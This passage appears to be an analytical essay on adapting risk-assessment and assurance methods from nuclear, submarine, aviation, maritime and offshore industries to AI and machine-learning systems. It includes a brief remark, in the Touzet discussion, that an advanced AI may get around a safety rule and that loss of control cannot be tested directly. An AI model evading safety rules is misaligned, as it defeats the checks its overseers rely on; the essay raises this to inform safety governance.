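Deterministic analysis covers only a preset list of accidents. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident resulted from a series of equipment failures and human errors, the kind of combination this approach had struggled to predict. The nuclear industry then relied more on probabilistic risk assessment, which maps thousands of possible accident sequences and estimates the likelihood of each step from component records, tests and expert judgement. It can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, as long as someone has thought of the sequence and accounted for any shared causes of failure.

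*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that probabilistic risk assessment suits AI because it has worked well where historical data are limited. Touzet and colleagues describe one adaptation that places each risk in a broad band of likelihood instead of giving it a precise probability. Broad bands reflect weak evidence better, but they don't settle the shutdown decision. If each band covered a factor of ten, an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 100 either way would span about four bands.

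SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, certifies a submarine only on evidence that others can verify, such as a demonstration of the hull's strength at a given pressure. It does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. However, submarine engineers have used such estimates for new hazards, including fires in lithium-ion batteries, to help improve a design.

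Touzet and colleagues propose combining the two approaches to govern advanced AI. In one version, developers would estimate the probability and severity of a wide range of harms, and regulators would compare these estimates with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, they argue that the probability "must be zero" and that developers should have to prove their system is safe.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently supply such proofs for advanced AI. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list all the credible accidents. It may get around a safety rule, and researchers cannot directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of the system. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into AI designs whose safety people can verify.

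Combining probabilistic assessment with fixed tests is sensible, because the assessment can find dangerous sequences that a fixed list omits, and the tests don't depend on an uncertain probability. But requiring zero risk goes beyond what the five industries do. A proof of safety applies only under its assumptions, so a reactor that passes its pipe-break test can still melt down in some other way, and an aircraft that can climb on one engine might lose both.

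The comparison also mixes different kinds of deterministic tools. In cybersecurity, for example, it includes a score for the severity of known software flaws, which does not guarantee safety. The five industries offer better support for requiring AI developers to pass fixed tests of severe scenarios than for requiring them to prove that a disaster is impossible.

### What the National Academies recommend

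The National Academies committee concluded that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. It listed ten research gaps, several of which concern the weaknesses of average scores. For example, the committee wants public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and label each with how much harm could result. Developers would then have to train a model whose risk stays below a tolerable level across a range of scenario frequencies.

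Suppose two driving models have the following expected harm per trip, in invented units, and the tolerable level is 3:

| Model | Clear weather | Fog | Average if 1% of trips are in fog | Average if 10% are in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Model A is better if fog is rare, but it fails the test if 10% of trips are in fog. Model B passes in both cases, though it causes twice as much harm as A in clear weather. To choose B, the developer only needs to know that fog affects no more than 12.5% of trips, the point at which B reaches the limit. The committee accepts that a single model designed for every possibility may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggests research on models that also adapt as conditions change. The approach still depends on someone including fog among the scenarios.

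Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a network has a certain property, might provide stronger evidence. However, the committee says current methods can only handle networks orders of magnitude smaller than modern perception models. These methods also mostly prove that small changes to an image don't alter the network's answer, and a change in the weather is often much harder to describe mathematically. Researchers have mainly studied how well models perform under expected conditions, and more recently under slightly different ones. The committee found that they had largely neglected whether a system can cope with or recover from conditions nobody predicted.

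The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It recommends test tracks combined with detailed simulations, because no track can reproduce enough combinations of conditions. Experts would regularly change the test scenarios so that developers could not design a system just to pass them. After release, built-in monitoring and periodic audits would check that the system was still safe.

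The committee also proposes an independent, publicly funded body to which developers would report crashes and near misses. It would publish its analyses, and developers would have to remove the causes of these incidents from systems already in use. Aviation has long had similar arrangements.

Most of the committee's technical proposals are for research that nobody has completed. Developers also have to demonstrate safety before release using simulations, tests and less serious incidents, because counting deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They then need reasons to think that this evidence is relevant to fatal crashes. The reporting scheme requires no scientific breakthrough, so regulators could introduce it much sooner.

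### An argument that changes with the system

DNV's current guidance asks companies to justify their confidence in the whole system that contains an AI model. Its recommended practice, DNV-RP-0671, requires an assurance case, a structured argument linking each claim about a system to evidence. DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives the example of a claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. That claim depends on the vision model handling fog and the navigation system remaining reliable with the model's output. Engineers support each claim with tests, simulations and monitoring, then judge whether the evidence is good enough or the ship needs to change.

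They repeat the relevant parts after an update or when new evidence arrives. In the presentation *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, DNV researcher Hafver (2025) lists gaps in knowledge among the main difficulties of AI assurance. DNV responds by assessing risk and uncertainty explicitly. For energy networks, DNV also wants explicit guardrails and a way for people to override the system, according to OGN's *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital*.

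DNV divides a system into modules to keep the work manageable. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, argue that engineers should control risk by enforcing limits at each level of a system and recording them as "assurance contracts". On the ship, the vision team might promise to detect a buoy at 500 metres in fog, and the navigation team might promise to avoid anything detected at that distance. If the vision team retrains its model, it checks that the model still detects the buoy at 500 metres, and the navigation team may not need to redo any work.

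This saves effort only if the contracts cover everything that matters. A retrained vision model might still detect buoys at 500 metres but raise so many more false alarms that the crew starts to ignore its alarms, even though both teams have met their contracts. DNV recognises that hazards can come from interactions between the parts of a system, so engineers still need to test the ship as a whole.

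If an assurance case depends on 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 82%. Touzet and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that it is unsafe.

DNV's method makes missing evidence easier to notice but doesn't supply it. If the ship has completed 50 test voyages in fog without an accident, the rule of three shows only that its accident rate is probably below 6% per voyage, so even a well-organised argument based on those voyages would be weak.

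### Who has to prove what in Norway

Norwegian petroleum regulation puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to use a new technology. Operators must set criteria for its development, testing and use, and show under representative conditions that it meets the safety requirements. They must also document that a new solution is as safe as an accepted one. Lootz and colleagues also describe a principle that high uncertainty or severe potential consequences call for caution. Under these rules, missing evidence counts against the model, whereas in the expected-loss calculation an operator could justify carrying on by choosing an optimistic probability.

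Companies do not always follow these rules. Lootz and colleagues met developers and managers who did not know that they had to qualify new technology before using it, though other developers understood major accidents well and were keen to qualify their systems properly. Some suppliers changed their software without telling the buyer, and it was sometimes unclear which company would maintain a model. Many models were right only 70, 80 or 90% of the time in tests. These observations come from audits and meetings, so they don't show how common each problem is.

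Rejecting a data-driven model can reduce safety, because the operator then has to rely on something else, which may be worse. The chief executive of a large operating company on the Norwegian shelf told the regulator in an interview that the biggest risk with AI is not using it, though he was referring to which companies would win or lose.

### The alternatives make mistakes too

Expert judgement can also be very wrong, as it was for the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. If the highest acceptable risk had been 1 in 10,000, the two groups would have made opposite decisions about whether to launch.

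NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which includes the engineers' estimate. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been about one in a million.

Managers and engineers had access to the same physics, so physical knowledge alone did not prevent a thousandfold disagreement. Simple statistics could have helped by showing that the flight record was far too short to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, and by the rule of three, that record could exclude only loss rates above about 1 in 8. But a model trained only on whether those 24 flights succeeded would have predicted that shuttles never fail, so it could not have replaced the engineers.

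A fair test compares the model with whatever the operator would use instead. The best AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the physics-based ensemble did, so rejecting them because they learned from data would have been a mistake. The comparison is harder for extremely rare accidents, because there are too few to show which method is better. The Shuttle example is a reason to distrust confident estimates from any source, but it doesn't justify trusting an untested model.

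An operator can benefit from an unproven model by letting it add precautions but not remove any. Suppose a crew's own checks catch 90 of every 100 dangerous situations, and a model catches half of those they miss. Together they catch 95. But if the crew become less careful because they rely on the model, and their checks catch only 75, the total falls to 87 or 88, which is worse than having no model. A trial therefore needs to measure the crew and the model together.

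### Jobs that suit the model

Data-driven models are well suited to frequent faults. If a plant has 200 minor pump faults a year, its operator can soon measure how many the model misses, and a miss usually means only a late repair. The models also suit routine monitoring when errors are easy to see and do little harm. Lootz and colleagues list several such uses offshore, including condition-based maintenance and image recognition to detect corrosion. Most of these systems support a human decision. The list is evidence of what companies use, not of how well it works, though companies can measure performance in these jobs.

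Ranking pipe sections for inspection doesn't require accurate probabilities. A model could exaggerate every probability by a factor of ten without changing the order. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sections have serious corrosion, and a company can inspect 100. Choosing at random would find two of the 20 on average. If the model ranks 12 of them in its top 100, inspecting those sections finds six times as many.

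Eight of the remaining 900 sections are seriously corroded, so a low ranking does not show that a section is safe. The company can keep checking for such misses by inspecting some low-ranked sections at random, which also provides new data that the model's choices have not distorted. This check is slow, because if the company used 10 of its 100 inspections this way, it would find a missed section in only about one round in ten.

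If an operator cancels a shutdown because a model reports a low risk, and the model is wrong, the result could be a disaster. To show from the record alone that the risk in such cases is below 1 in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 comparable cases without a disaster. At one decision a day, collecting them would take about 82 years, and the plant would have to stay much the same throughout. Without that evidence, the operator needs another reason to believe that the plant will survive if the model is wrong, such as a physical limit or a separate layer of protection that engineers have tested.
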